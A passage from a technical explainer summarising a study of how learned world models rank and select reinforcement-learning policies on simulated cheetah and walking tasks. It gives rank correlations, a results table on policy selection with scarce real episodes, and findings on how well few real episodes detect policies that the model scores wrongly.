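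If both policies start from the same scenes and the world model makes similar mistakes on both, the covariance is large and a few pairs are enough.

Ariq and Ahmad (2026), in *World Models Need Not Be Right to Rank Policies Right*, tested this on two simulated tasks, a running cheetah and a walking figure. Their world model predicts lists of numbers, not video, and the simulator stands in for the real robot. The model ranked 45 policies per task well, with Kendall rank correlations of 0.96 and 0.80. But its errors on two policies run from the same starting state had correlations of only 0.007 and 0.09, so matching the starting states helped very little. Ariq and Ahmad explain that different policies soon reach different states, where the model makes different errors. On the walking task, the correlation fell from 0.16 to 0.02 as the states that the two policies visited became less alike.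 Matching might therefore help more with two neighbouring checkpoints than with two unrelated policies.

They also built a selection method that uses model scores to order the comparisons but eliminates a policy only on evidence from real episodes. They compared it with a method that uses only real episodes and repeatedly drops the worst policies. The table shows how far the chosen policy fell short of the best one on the walking task (normalised, where 0 is best).

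| Real episodes | With the world model | Real episodes only |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.032 | 0.036 |
| 32 | 0.019 | 0.028 |
| 64 | 0.018 | 0.012 |

The world model helped only when real episodes were scarce. On the cheetah task, the model's ranking was enough to pick a nearly optimal policy without any real episodes.

A few real episodes were not enough to detect policies that the model scored wrongly. Ariq and Ahmad took ten policies per task and trained them further inside the model, which made them perform worse in the simulator. One cheetah policy's real score fell from 329 to 150 while its score in the model stayed at about 372. With two or four real episodes per comparison, their method detected none of these failures. With eight, it detected two-thirds of them on the cheetah task but none on the walking task.
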